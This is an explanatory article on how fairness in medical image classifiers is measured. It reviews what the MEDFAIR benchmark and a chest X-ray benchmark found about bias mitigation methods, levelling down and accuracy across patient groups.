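# What MEDFAIR and similar benchmarks found about fairness methods and accuracy in medical imaging

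## Measuring fairness in a diagnostic image classifier

A diagnostic image classifier takes a medical image, such as a chest X-ray or a photograph of a skin lesion, and outputs a score for the presence of disease. These classifiers often work better for some patients than for others. Researchers usually group patients by a sensitive attribute, such as age, sex, race or skin type, and compare the groups. One group may have more missed disease or more false alarms than another. Researchers now have many bias mitigation methods, which change the data, the training or the outputs to reduce these differences.

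The performance gap between two patient groups can narrow because results improve for the worse-served group or because they deteriorate for the better-served one, so a smaller gap does not necessarily mean that any patient is better off. Evaluating a method that narrows the gap therefore requires checking how performance changes for each group. *MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022) compared eleven training methods on ten medical datasets, and other teams have run similar tests.

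### Training, scores and thresholds

A developer starts with images that carry a label, diseased (y = 1) or healthy (y = 0), and adjusts the classifier's internal weights until the average error on those images is as small as possible. The error on one image, its loss, is small when the classifier gave the correct label a high probability and grows steeply for confident mistakes. This ordinary procedure has the name empirical risk minimisation (ERM), and it is the baseline for the methods below. Group membership plays no part in it. One can still write the average as a sum over groups, here A and B:

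$$\text{average loss} = p_A L_A + p_B L_B$$

where $L_A$ is the average loss in group A and $p_A$ is that group's share of the training images. If group B supplies one image in ten, a change to the classifier can hurt group B by almost nine times as much as it helps group A and still lower the average.

The trained classifier outputs a score S. A clinic usually needs a yes or a no, so someone picks a threshold and treats every score at or above it as positive. Comparing these decisions with the true labels gives counts of true and false positives (TP, FP) and true and false negatives (TN, FN), and from them two rates:

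$$\text{TPR} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN} \qquad \text{FPR} = \frac{FP}{FP + TN}$$

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of truly positive images that the classifier labels positive. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of truly negative images that it labels positive. Lowering the threshold raises each rate or leaves it unchanged.

The meaning of "positive" varies between studies, which causes much confusion. If the label is a disease, a false positive is a false alarm. But several chest X-ray studies use the label "no finding", where positive means healthy, so a false positive is a sick patient whom the classifier labels healthy.

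### The underdiagnosis finding

The measurement to which later studies keep returning uses that second label. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained a standard image network on three public collections: MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital, CheXpert from Stanford, and ChestX-ray14 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They also trained it on a pool of all three, with 707,626 images from 129,819 patients. They repeated each training run with five random seeds and chose a single threshold for all patients, the one with the best F1 score (a compromise between missing positives and raising false ones). For each group s they then computed the underdiagnosis rate:

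$$\text{FPR}_s = P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid s,\; Y = 0)$$

Here $\hat{Y}$ is the classifier's decision and Y the true label, so this is the chance that a patient with disease gets "no finding". In MIMIC-CXR, the rate was higher for female patients, patients under 20, Black patients, Hispanic patients and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. It was often higher still for patients in two of these groups. For example, Hispanic women had a higher rate than white women. In the NIH images, the rate was highest for men and patients over 80, although the test set had only 37 "no finding" images from patients over 80.

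Groups with more underdiagnosis tended to have less overdiagnosis. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this as a sign of selective error, since a classifier that was merely noisier for some groups would make more mistakes in both directions. But the same pattern appears when one group's scores are somewhat higher than another's and both share a single threshold. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) made this point in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* using CheXpert, where "no finding" applies to 9% of Black women over 40 and 21% of Black women under 40. They argued that a single threshold should produce unequal error rates in groups that differ this much. Their other objection, that the test labels may carry the same bias as the training labels, is harder to answer.

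Newer classifiers still show the gap. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested a model trained on X-rays paired with text, without disease labels. On 666 CheXpert images, it detected three conditions about as well as board-certified radiologists or better, but its underdiagnosis gaps for those conditions were larger. Chavoshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic Bias in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, tested three large pretrained models on 1.3 million X-rays and found the widest gaps between age groups.

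### Ranking, calibration and two kinds of fairness

Telling a shifted score from a poorer classifier requires a measure with no threshold in it. The usual one is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which equals the probability that a random diseased case scores above a random healthy one:

$$\text{AUC} = P(S_{\text{diseased}} > S_{\text{healthy}})$$

An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Within one group, AUC depends only on the order of that group's scores. Adding 0.1 to every score in group B leaves its AUC unchanged but raises its true and false positive rates at the shared threshold.

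Race gaps come mostly from using a shared threshold. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models within each of two hospitals that recorded race, and no model showed a statistically significant race difference in AUC. At the shared threshold, however, 107 of the models had a significant race difference in false positive rate (where positive means disease) at one hospital, with a median of 12 extra false positives per 100 images without the finding. At the other hospital, 54 models had a significant difference, with a median of 6. A developer can address such gaps by changing thresholds, without retraining. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022) also found no significant AUC difference between Black and white patients under ERM, but it found much lower AUC in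 older patients than in younger ones, which changing thresholds cannot fix.

Thresholds can matter a great deal even when ranking hardly changes. *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (2026) combined reweighted training with new thresholds on the Vietnamese VinDr-CXR images. The share of missed positives in the worse-served sex fell from 0.705 to 0.157, while mean average precision, a ranking measure, rose only from 0.611 to 0.635. Such figures warrant some caution, because lowering a threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms.

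Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. For example, about 20 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% should have the disease. A common summary, the expected calibration error, averages the disagreement over bands of predicted risk. Ferrante and Echeveste (2024), in *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications*, point out that this error gets worse as the test sample shrinks, so a classifier can look badly calibrated for a minority group simply because the group is small.

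Group fairness is the aim of making a chosen performance or prediction measure equal across groups. The version that matters most here is equalised odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, defined for a sensitive attribute with two values, 0 and 1, as

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=y) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=y), \quad y \in \{0,1\}$$

where A now stands for the attribute. In words, both groups have the same TPR and the same FPR. A perfect classifier meets the condition. So does a classifier that declares every patient healthy, as Hardt and colleagues note, because both its rates are zero in every group. Zong and colleagues turn the criterion into a score, one minus the average of the absolute TPR difference and the absolute FPR difference, and on that scale the useless classifier gets full marks. Their main measure of group fairness is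 simpler: the highest group AUC minus the lowest.

Equalised odds also conflicts with calibration when disease is more common in one group. Suppose 30% of group A and 10% of group B are ill, and the classifier has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 10% in both. Out of 1,000 patients in each group, 240 of the 310 positive results in group A are correct, or 77%, compared with 80 of 170 in group B, or 47%. A calibrated classifier would have to assign different risks to the same positive result in the two groups. Zhang and colleagues cite the general theorem that an imperfect classifier cannot have both calibration within every group and equalised odds when disease rates differ.

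Max-min fairness drops equality as the goal. It aims to make performance for the worst-served group as high as possible:

$$h^* = \arg\max_{h} \; \min_{s} \; U_s(h)$$

where h ranges over the possible classifiers and $U_s(h)$ is the performance of h in group s, for instance its AUC. Nobody knows the best attainable value in practice, so researchers use a relative version, in which the fairer of two classifiers is the one whose worst-served group does better.

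### What the methods change

Most bias mitigation methods in these studies modify the ERM average. The simplest is resampling, in which the developer trains the classifier on images from small groups more often so that every group has equal weight. In the formula above, $p_A$ and $p_B$ both become one half.

Penalty methods add a term, $\lambda D$, to the average loss. $D$ measures how much each group's scores differ from those of all patients with the same true label, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. One variant compares only the mean scores, and another compares the full distributions. $D$ does not measure accuracy, and it is zero for a classifier that gives every patient the same score.

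Adversarial methods train a second network to predict the sensitive attribute from the classifier's internal features, while training the classifier to make that prediction fail. Disentangling methods try to separate the features that carry the attribute from those that carry the disease, and base the diagnosis on the latter. Both are forms of fair representation learning, which trains a model to remove information about the sensitive attribute from its internal features. A related method that needs less computation leaves the pretrained network unchanged and applies a formula to its output features. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) used this method to remove the information about sex, race and age that a linear classifier could detect, and the underdiagnosis gaps between age groups shrank.

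Some developers train a separate classifier for each group, either as a final layer on top of shared features or as a complete model. A complete model for a small group is trained only on that group's few images.

Worst-group training, the training counterpart of max-min fairness, minimises the highest group loss instead of the average loss. Its standard form, group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO), gives more weight to groups with high loss after each training step.

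General robustness methods do not use group labels. SWAD (stochastic weight averaging densely) averages the network's weights over many successive training steps to find a region where small changes in the weights barely affect the loss. Data augmentation trains the network on randomly cropped, flipped or rotated copies of the images. Researchers use both methods in the hope that a more robust classifier will perform better for every group, including the worst-served one.

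A developer can also adjust a classifier's decisions after training. Hardt and colleagues showed how to reach equalised odds from any existing score by setting a different threshold for each group. The method sometimes also requires making some decisions at random, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues objected that this amounts to deliberately worsening the classifier for particular groups.

### Four ways to close a gap

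A classifier trained with empirical risk minimization (ERM) might reach 90% accuracy in group A and 80% in group B, and four methods could each narrow this ten-point gap.

| Result | Group A | Group B | Gap | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 90 | 80 | 10 | 80 |
| Both groups gain | 91 | 86 | 5 | 86 |
| A trade | 87 | 83 | 4 | 83 |
| Levelling down | 80 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Loss for all groups | 78 | 77 | 1 | 77 |

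Levelling down means closing a gap by making results worse for the better-served group without improving them for the worse-served one. Here, group A gets another 100 wrong diagnoses per 1,000 patients, while group B gets no fewer than before. Loss for all groups is a stronger result, where every group does worse than under ERM even if the gap shrinks. Zong and colleagues regard such a loss as a breach of the medical duty to do no harm.

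Ranking the four methods by gap alone puts levelling down first, the method that lowered accuracy for all groups second, just one point behind, and the only method that helped every group last. Worst-group accuracy puts the method that helped every group (91/86) first and the one that harmed every group (78/77) last, but it ties levelling down with ERM at 80, even though group A lost ten points under levelling down. The trade between groups is harder to judge on any single number. If the groups are equally large, overall accuracy stays at 85%, but if four patients in five belong to group A, it drops from 88% to 86.2%. Ferrante and Echeveste therefore ask researchers to report average performance and the performance of every group, alongside any gap or worst-group figure.

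Small gaps are also noisy. With 1,000 test patients per group, the standard error of a difference between two accuracies near 80% is almost two percentage points, so the sample is too small to distinguish the table's gap of 0 from its gap of 1, or its gap of 4 from its gap of 5.

Ferrante and Echeveste offer a useful test of whether a method has achieved anything, which is to compare it with coin tosses. If coin tosses replace half of the ERM classifier's decisions, its accuracies for the two groups fall to 70% and 65%. The gap is then five points, the same as for the method that helped both groups.

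*Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026) compares several ways of removing demographic traces from X-rays before diagnosis. The untreated baseline had a median AUC gap between age groups of 0.052 and a worst-group AUC of 0.731. One neutraliser cut the gap to 0.019, the smallest in the comparison, but its worst-group AUC was 0.490, slightly below chance. A separately marked entry for the same type of neutraliser had nearly the same gap, 0.022, but a worst-group AUC of 0.765.

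## MEDFAIR: eleven methods on ten medical datasets

A result from one dataset, like the comparison of X-ray neutralisers above, doesn't show whether a method works in general or only suits those images. Researchers who propose a bias mitigation method often test it on a couple of datasets, with their own network and their own way of picking the final model, which makes their results hard to compare. Zong and colleagues presented MEDFAIR at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2023 as a common test. They ran ERM and ten other methods under the same conditions, and none of the ten did significantly better than ERM. However, the statistical test was so demanding that a method could beat ERM on every dataset and still fail it, which weakens the evidence against the methods.

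### Datasets and training

All ten datasets are public. They cover several kinds of image and range from 110 brain scans to 370,955 chest X-rays.

| Dataset | Images or scans | What the classifier predicts | Sensitive attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 370,955 chest X-rays | "No finding" | Age, sex, race |
| CheXpert | 222,793 chest X-rays | "No finding" | Age, sex, race |
| Fitzpatrick17k | 16,012 skin photographs | Malignancy | Skin type |
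| HAM10000 | 9,948 skin lesion images | Malignancy | Age, sex |
| OL3I | 8,139 abdominal CT slices | Ischaemic heart disease a year later | Age, sex |
| ADNI 1.5T | 550 brain MRI scans | Alzheimer's disease | Age, sex |
| PAPILA | 420 retinal photographs | Glaucoma | Age, sex |
| OCT | 384 three-dimensional retinal scans | Macular degeneration | Age |
| COVID-CT-MD | 308 lung CT scans | COVID-19 | Age, sex |
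| ADNI 3T | 110 brain MRI scans | Alzheimer's disease | Age, sex |

Zong and colleagues randomly split most of the two-dimensional datasets into 80% for training, 10% for validation (choosing settings) and 10% for testing. They split the three-dimensional scans and PAPILA into 70%, 10% and 20%. The small datasets therefore have tiny test sets. PAPILA's test set has about 84 photographs. About 36 of them come from the younger age group, and only about three of those show glaucoma. Moving one photograph with glaucoma from the top of the model's ranking to the bottom would change that group's AUC by a third.

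MEDFAIR compares ERM with ten alternatives: resampling, GroupDRO, SWAD, SAM (sharpness-aware minimisation), three adversarial methods (LAFTR, CFair and LNL), two disentangling methods (EnD and ODR), and DomainInd, which gives each group its own final layer. CFair also tries to match the groups' features separately among diseased and healthy patients. SAM is related to SWAD and looks for low-loss weights whose neighbours also have low loss.

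Zong and colleagues used the same network for every method: ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier with 18 layers. They chose it to avoid overfitting the small datasets and to stay close to the networks in the original papers. For each combination of method, dataset and attribute, they tried 20 settings and then reported the mean of three random seeds. The project took more than 7,000 trained models and 6,800 hours of GPU time.

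Twenty tries cover a method's options less thoroughly when it has more settings to tune. ERM has one, the learning rate, while ODR has five. A later benchmark, described below, repeats the comparison with more tuning.

Besides in-distribution tests, Zong and colleagues took models trained on one dataset and tested them, without further adjustment, on another with the same label. They did this in both directions between CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, and from ADNI 1.5T to ADNI 3T (the numbers refer to the strength of the scanner's magnet).

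### Choosing which trained model to keep

Twenty settings produce twenty candidate models, and researchers have to choose one. Many papers on bias mitigation barely describe this choice, although it can matter as much as the method. Zong and colleagues compared three selection rules, all applied to the validation images.

The usual rule keeps the model with the best overall performance. If most patients belong to one group, that group largely decides the outcome.

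Minimax Pareto selection first discards every dominated model. One model dominates another if it is at least as good for every group and better for at least one. The rule then picks the remaining model with the highest AUC in its worst-served group. The third rule, distance to optimal (DTO), combines the best AUC that any candidate reached for each group into an imaginary ideal model and picks the candidate closest to it.

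The three rules can each pick a different model. Suppose 80% of the patients are in group A, and overall AUC is roughly the weighted average of the two groups' AUCs (multiplied by 100 here, as in MEDFAIR).

| Candidate | AUC in group A | AUC in group B | Picked by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 | 78 | Best overall |
| 2 | 88 | 82 | Distance to optimal |
| 3 | 85 | 84 | Minimax Pareto |
| 4 | 84 | 80 | None |

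Candidate 1 has the highest weighted average, 89.2, and candidate 3 has the highest worst-group score. Candidate 2 dominates candidate 4 and is closest to the ideal model, which would score 92 and 84. It is 4.5 points from that ideal, compared with 6 for candidate 1 and 7 for candidate 3.

For ERM, Pareto selection raised the worst-served group's test AUC in 14 of 18 dataset-attribute pairs, compared with choosing the best overall model. (One of the 14, sex in PAPILA, repeats figures printed elsewhere for sex in ADNI 1.5T and looks like a copying error.) The largest gain was for age in COVID-CT-MD, from 57.0 to 65.0. But for age in the OCT scans, the worst group's AUC fell from 98.3 to 91.4. That validation set has fewer than 40 scans, and with so few, selecting on the worst group alone will sometimes pick a model that scored well by chance.

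To compare the methods, Zong and colleagues used Pareto selection and stopped each training run once the worst group's validation AUC had failed to improve for five passes through the data. The baseline, ERM, ignored group membership while adjusting its weights, but the group labels helped decide when to stop training and which model to keep. A developer with no interest in fairness would not run ERM this way. The other ten methods therefore had to improve on a baseline that already included a simple step to improve fairness.

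### How the rank tests work

AUC differences on 110 brain scans and on 370,955 X-rays are not comparable, so Zong and colleagues compared ranks. For each dataset-attribute pair, the best method gets rank 1 and the worst gets rank 11. Each method's average rank over the pairs is $R_j$. If the methods were all equally good, every $R_j$ would tend towards 6.

The Friedman test asks whether the averages are further from 6 than chance would explain. With k methods and N pairs, its statistic is

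$$\chi^2_F = \frac{12N}{k(k+1)} \sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(R_j - \frac{k+1}{2}\right)^2$$

If this is large enough, the Nemenyi test looks at individual methods. Two of them differ significantly if their average ranks are further apart than a critical difference:

$$CD = q\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}$$

The factor q grows with the number of methods, because comparing more methods creates more chances of a fluke. At the usual 5% significance level, q is 2.34 for three methods and 3.22 for eleven.

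The listed datasets and attributes form 20 dataset-attribute pairs, which would make the critical difference for eleven methods about 3.4 ranks. The in-distribution results in the appendix cover only 18 pairs, because ADNI 3T is used only to test models trained on ADNI 1.5T. With 18 pairs, the critical difference is about 3.6 ranks.

The same formula gives a threshold of about 0.78 for the three selection rules. On worst-group AUC, Pareto selection had an average rank of 1.49 and best-overall selection 2.53, so the difference of 1.04 is significant. On overall AUC the order reverses, with 1.56 for best-overall selection and 2.29 for Pareto selection. Zong and colleagues conclude that Pareto selection need not significantly reduce overall AUC. That is true, but the difference of 0.73 is only just below the threshold, so some reduction seems likely.

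The test becomes much harder to pass with eleven methods. A method that finished exactly one place above ERM in all 18 pairs would have an average rank only 1.0 better, far short of the 3.6 needed for significance. ERM also ranked well, averaging 4.63 on overall AUC, so a significantly better method would have needed an average rank of about 1.07, which requires first place in at least 17 of the 18 pairs.

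The tests on a second dataset are weaker still because they cover only eight pairs, which raises the critical difference to about 5.3 ranks. ERM's average rank on worst-group AUC was 3.88, so even a method that came first in all eight pairs would have led it by only 2.88 ranks. No method could have beaten ERM significantly on this measure, and the same holds for overall AUC. The lack of a significant winner in these tests is therefore almost no evidence about whether the methods help at a new hospital.

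Part of the difficulty comes from making all 55 pairwise comparisons between methods, when only the ten with ERM are of interest. A standard correction for ten comparisons would lower the in-distribution threshold to about 3.1 ranks. *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets" for All Pairwise Comparisons* shows that more powerful procedures exist even for comparing all the methods with each other.

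The Friedman test also assumes that the pairs are independent, but they are not. The 18 pairs come from nine datasets, and CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR supply three pairs each. SWAD and ERM do not use the sensitive attribute in training, so their models for age, sex and race in CheXpert are nearly the same model evaluated three times. SWAD's overall AUCs were 88.75, 88.79 and 88.75. Counting such results as separate evidence probably makes it too easy for chance differences to appear significant. Counting each dataset once would raise the critical difference to about 5 ranks. The test also has little power to detect a small real gain, and only more independent datasets would fix both problems.

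### No significant improvement over ERM

Zong and colleagues first confirmed that ERM performs unequally across groups in most datasets. With Pareto selection, its AUC gap ranged from 0.02 points between sexes in CheXpert to 24.9 points between age groups in PAPILA. Some of the larger gaps are surely noise, since the gap cannot be negative and so random error in small groups pushes it up.

These are the average ranks for the eleven methods, where a lower number is better:

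| Method | Worst-group AUC | AUC gap | Overall AUC | Worst-group AUC on a second dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAD | 2.79 | 6.41 | 2.80 | 1.75 |
| LAFTR | 4.55 | 5.58 | 5.25 | 6.38 |
| ODR | 4.79 | 5.71 | 4.74 | 5.12 |
| ERM | 5.12 | 5.64 | 4.63 | 3.88 |
| GroupDRO | 5.69 | 5.20 | 6.32 | 8.25 |
| Resampling | 6.13 | 7.49 | 5.52 | 5.50 |
| CFair | 6.60 | 6.38 | 6.22 | 7.19 |
| LNL | 7.05 | 5.64 | 7.80 | 7.88 |
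| DomainInd | 7.10 | 6.48 | 6.72 | 6.00 |
| SAM | 7.83 | 6.35 | 7.67 | 7.25 |
| EnD | 8.19 | 5.35 | 8.33 | 6.81 |

No method significantly beat ERM on any of the three measures, either on the original dataset or on a second one. The methods did differ significantly from one another in worst-group AUC, with a Friedman statistic of about 40 against a threshold of 18.3. SWAD, for instance, was significantly better than EnD. Most of the methods are designed to narrow gaps between groups, but for the AUC gap the statistic is only about 7, so their ranks differ no more than expected by chance. GroupDRO, which trains specifically for the worst group, ranked slightly below ERM on worst-group AUC.

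SWAD is the only method with reasonable evidence of an improvement over ERM. Its worst-group AUC was higher than ERM's in 14 of the 18 in-distribution pairs and in seven of the eight tests on a second dataset. A fair coin would give 14 or more heads in 18 throws about 1.5% of the time, but SWAD was the best of ten methods, and the chance that at least one of ten coins would do so well is about 14%. Six of the 14 wins also come from the two chest X-ray datasets. The evidence is inconclusive but encouraging enough that a developer choosing one method from the list would have good reason to start with SWAD.

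In some datasets, SWAD narrowed the gap between groups without hurting the best group. Between age groups in HAM10000, the worst group's AUC rose from 77.5 to 86.7 and the best group's stayed at about 92, so the gap shrank by nine points. Across skin types in Fitzpatrick17k, the worst group gained 0.3 points and the best gained 3.3, which widened the gap from 3.7 to 6.8. A developer who cares about max-min fairness would prefer SWAD in both cases. One who wants equal performance across groups would reject it in the second, even though both AUCs rose. Zong and colleagues suggest that max-min fairness suits diagnosis, where helping one patient takes nothing from another, and that group fairness suits the allocation of scarce resources such as intensive care beds.

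Several methods that beat ERM on CheXpert lost their advantage on MIMIC-CXR. With age as the attribute, four methods raised the worst group's AUC on CheXpert well above ERM's 78.4: SWAD to 84.5, LAFTR to 83.5, ODR to 82.8 and CFair to 82.3. On MIMIC-CXR, SWAD models scored 76.7, LAFTR and CFair models 76.1, and ODR models 74.3, against 76.5 for ERM. The gains on CheXpert may have been partly luck, because the youngest of the five age groups makes up less than 1% of that dataset, or about 180 test images.

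The race gap seems to depend more on the test data than on the training data. On CheXpert images, ERM's gap was 0.16 points after training on CheXpert and 0.13 after training on MIMIC-CXR. On MIMIC-CXR images, the gap was 0.85 after training on MIMIC-CXR and 1.28 after training on CheXpert. Differences in the label quality or difficulty of the two hospitals' images would produce this pattern, and retraining on the same images can do little to correct either.

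### Which groups gained and which lost

Average ranks don't show how individual groups fared. The appendix reports the lowest group AUC and the gap, which add up to the highest group AUC. The table below uses these figures to compare the five fair representation learning methods with ERM. Each cell shows the change from ERM in AUC points, first for the worse-served group and then for the better-served one. The last column is for models trained on CheXpert and tested on MIMIC-CXR.

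| Method | CheXpert, race | MIMIC-CXR, race | OCT, age | CheXpert to MIMIC-CXR, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM's AUCs | 87.84 / 88.00 | 85.52 / 86.37 | 91.44 / 98.75 | 81.40 / 82.68 |
| LAFTR | +0.14 / +0.02 | +0.15 / +0.05 | +6.06 / +1.25 | +0.36 / −0.16 |
| CFair | −0.11 / −0.21 | +0.01 / −0.14 | +5.53 / +1.15 | −0.42 / −1.27 |
| LNL | −1.27 / −1.31 | −1.25 / −1.23 | +4.64 / +1.04 | −0.80 / −1.39 |
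| EnD | −1.02 / −1.17 | −0.57 / −0.89 | +7.67 / +1.25 | +0.20 / −0.58 |
| ODR | −0.04 / −0.17 | +0.06 / −0.10 | +7.49 / +1.25 | +0.80 / +0.02 |

For race in CheXpert, four of the five methods narrowed the gap and lowered the AUC of both groups. The clearest case is EnD, which reduced the gap from 0.16 to 0.01 but lowered both groups' AUC by more than a point. In MIMIC-CXR, EnD again narrowed the gap and lowered both AUCs. CFair, also in MIMIC-CXR, came close to pure levelling down, leaving the worse-served group's AUC unchanged and slightly lowering the better-served group's. ODR did better than ERM for both groups there, though by only 0.02 for the better-served one.

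All five methods clearly beat the baseline in the OCT column, in large part because Pareto selection picked a bad ERM model for that dataset. The ERM model with the best overall performance scored 98.3 in its worst group, and only EnD and ODR beat that.

Fourteen in-distribution pairs have exactly two groups, which makes 70 comparisons for these five methods. Both the lower and the higher AUC fell in 32 comparisons, both rose in 23, and one rose while the other fell in 15. For sex and race in the two chest X-ray datasets, which have by far the largest test sets, both fell in 14 of 20 comparisons and both rose in two. LNL and EnD account for eight of the 14, with losses between 0.3 and 1.6 points. The other six losses are under half a point, and several are too small to mean anything. In seven of the 14 the gap narrowed as well. (The appendix does not name the worse-served group, so in a few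 of these comparisons the groups may have changed places.)

ERM's results give a rough measure of the noise. ERM doesn't use the attribute in training, so its results for different attributes in one dataset differ only through model selection, stopping time and chance. In MIMIC-CXR its overall AUC varied by 0.2 points between attributes. In HAM10000 it was 85.2 for sex and 90.0 for age, and in PAPILA it was 78.4 for sex and 65.0 for age, so a change of a few points in the small datasets is very weak evidence of a real effect.

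AUC also doesn't show how error rates change at the decision threshold. When patients in MIMIC-CXR were grouped by age, ERM wrongly labelled 54% of patients under 20 who had a finding as "no finding", compared with 15% of those over 80. GroupDRO narrowed this gap from 39 percentage points to 10. It lowered the rate in the youngest group to 36%, but raised it in all three groups over 40, to 26% in the oldest.

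MEDFAIR's main finding is "no significant improvement over ERM", which Zong and colleagues state on both the *MEDFAIR poster* and the project page. Citing the benchmark as evidence that fairness methods make every group worse goes beyond its conclusions. The two claims are easy to confuse because the paper does discuss methods that make both groups worse, but it does so to explain why group fairness is not enough, and it credits the finding to Zietlow and colleagues (2022), who studied computer vision models. The appendix includes cases where all groups did worse, mainly with LNL and EnD on chest X-rays, and many where both groups improved. Zong and colleagues did not test how often each happens.

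### Why the methods did not do better

Zong and colleagues think the methods failed to help consistently because each one targets a single source of bias, while medical datasets contain several. Resampling corrects for small groups, and disentangling is meant to address misleading correlations between the attribute and the disease. But a dataset may also have wrong labels, different disease rates between groups, or groups whose disease is harder to see. In MIMIC-CXR, for example, 25% of patients under 20 have a finding, compared with 77% of those over 80. Oversampling young patients does not change that difference. SWAD assumes nothing about the source of the bias, which may be why it ranked highest.

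The explanation is plausible, but MEDFAIR did not test it, since no experiment removed one source of bias and kept the others. The results for resampling fit it only loosely. If resampling works where group sizes are the problem, it should have helped most with age, where the groups are very unequal. It raised the worst age group's AUC from 77.5 to 82.7 in HAM10000, but lowered it from 78.4 to 61.2 in CheXpert and from 81.1 to 71.0 in MIMIC-CXR. The explanation is hard to refute, because one can always attribute such failures to some other source of bias. A more formal account below starts from the random test splits.

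MEDFAIR covers only binary classification. Zong and colleagues say that outlining organs or tumours, locating lesions and predicting quantities still need study, as do digital pathology and networks pretrained without labels. They also considered one attribute at a time, so the benchmark has no results for groups defined by two attributes, such as Hispanic women. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues often found the highest underdiagnosis rates in such groups. Race is recorded only as white or non-white, so if a method helped Black patients and harmed Asian patients by the same amount, MEDFAIR's race results might hardly change.

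## Chest X-rays: equal error rates with worse results for every group

The clearest evidence from medical imaging that bias mitigation can make every group worse off comes from a chest X-ray benchmark that Zhang and colleagues presented at the Conference on Health, Inference, and Learning in April 2022. When they increased the weight of three fairness penalties until error rates were equal across racial and ethnic groups, AUC fell and calibration worsened in every group. Earlier work on health records had found the same pattern. But the X-ray experiment covers one label, one hospital and one sensitive attribute, and a radiologist who checked a sample of the labels found more than a third of that sample wrong.

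### Nine methods against simple balancing

The benchmark uses 376,206 images from 65,152 patients in MIMIC-CXR and 222,792 images from 64,427 patients in CheXpert. For each dataset, Zhang and colleagues trained separate classifiers for "no finding", pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and fracture. They grouped patients by sex, age (four bands, from 18–40 to over 80), and race and ethnicity (white, Black or other).

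Every classifier was a DenseNet-121, a 121-layer neural network pretrained on everyday photographs. Zhang and colleagues set aside 16.7% of each dataset for testing and divided the rest into five folds. For each setting of each method, they trained five models, each on four folds, and used the remaining fold to decide when to stop training. They kept each method's setting with the highest worst-group AUC on these remaining folds, averaged over the five models. They calculated 95% confidence intervals from 250 random resamples (bootstrap samples) of the test data and the five models.

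Those intervals are probably too narrow for some measures. MIMIC-CXR has almost six images per patient, and images of the same patient resemble one another, so they carry less information than the same number of images from different people. Lotfinia and colleagues measured the effect by resampling whole patients instead of treating every image as independent. The difference between groups expected from chance alone became about 2.1 times as large for false positive rate but only 1.15 times as large for AUC, so conclusions about AUC are much safer.

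Zhang and colleagues chose balanced ERM (ERM with resampling by group) as the comparison model because it had done well for the worst-served group in earlier non-medical tests. They compared it with nine methods: plain ERM, a separate model for each group, four methods designed to achieve equalised odds, and three designed to help the worst-served patients.

The last three methods were GroupDRO, ARL and JTT. ARL (adversarially reweighted learning) trains a second network to put more weight on images the classifier gets wrong. JTT (just train twice) trains an ordinary model, then another with extra weight on the images the first one misclassified. Neither needs group labels. None of the three beat balanced ERM on any measure. GroupDRO made no significant difference to the worst-served group, while ARL and JTT seemed to produce worse models with poorer calibration. An earlier workshop version,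 *Improving the Fairness of Deep Chest X-ray Classifiers*, reported limited gains for the worst-served group on some measures, but the full paper concludes that no method outperforms balancing.

Balanced ERM sometimes beat plain ERM, especially on AUC. This seems to conflict with MEDFAIR, where resampling lowered the worst age group's AUC by ten points or more in the same two datasets. Group sizes probably explain much of the difference. The smallest age band in Zhang and colleagues' data has more than 13% of the images, so balancing at most roughly doubles its weight. MEDFAIR's youngest age group has less than 1% of the CheXpert images, so balancing five groups multiplies its weight by more than twenty. Training then repeats the same few images many times, and the network can memorise them.

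### Raising the weight of the penalty

Three of the equalised odds methods add a penalty, λD, to the average loss. MeanMatch penalises differences in the groups' mean scores, MMDMatch penalises differences in the full distributions, and the adversarial method penalises scores that let a second network, also given the label, predict the patient's group. All three also oversample small groups, so at λ = 0 each is identical to balanced ERM.

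Zhang and colleagues tried 13 weights between 0.1 and 100 for MeanMatch and MMDMatch, and 10 between 0.01 and 100 for the adversarial method. They plotted the results for "no finding" in MIMIC-CXR, with race and ethnicity as the sensitive attribute. For this label, a positive means the patient is healthy, so the FPR is the underdiagnosis rate.

With a large enough λ, all three methods achieved equalised odds, and the differences between groups in TPR, FPR and mean score went to zero. However, in every group, AUC fell and average loss and calibration error rose. No value of λ improved any measure for any group without worsening another, since every rise in TPR came with a rise in FPR, and vice versa. Zhang and colleagues call the drops in AUC "large" but show them only as curves, not in a table. For comparison, *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection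 models* reports an AUC of 0.85 for this label on MIMIC-CXR with an ordinary DenseNet-121.

One group can still have fewer missed diagnoses under such a model. At the shared threshold, ERM had both a higher FPR and a higher TPR for Black patients than for white patients, which here means it missed more of their disease but raised fewer false alarms. Closing both gaps could reduce the missed disease but increase false alarms. A clinic could get the same effect by raising the threshold for Black patients on the original classifier. Because that classifier ranks patients better, it would usually add fewer false alarms for the same reduction in missed disease.

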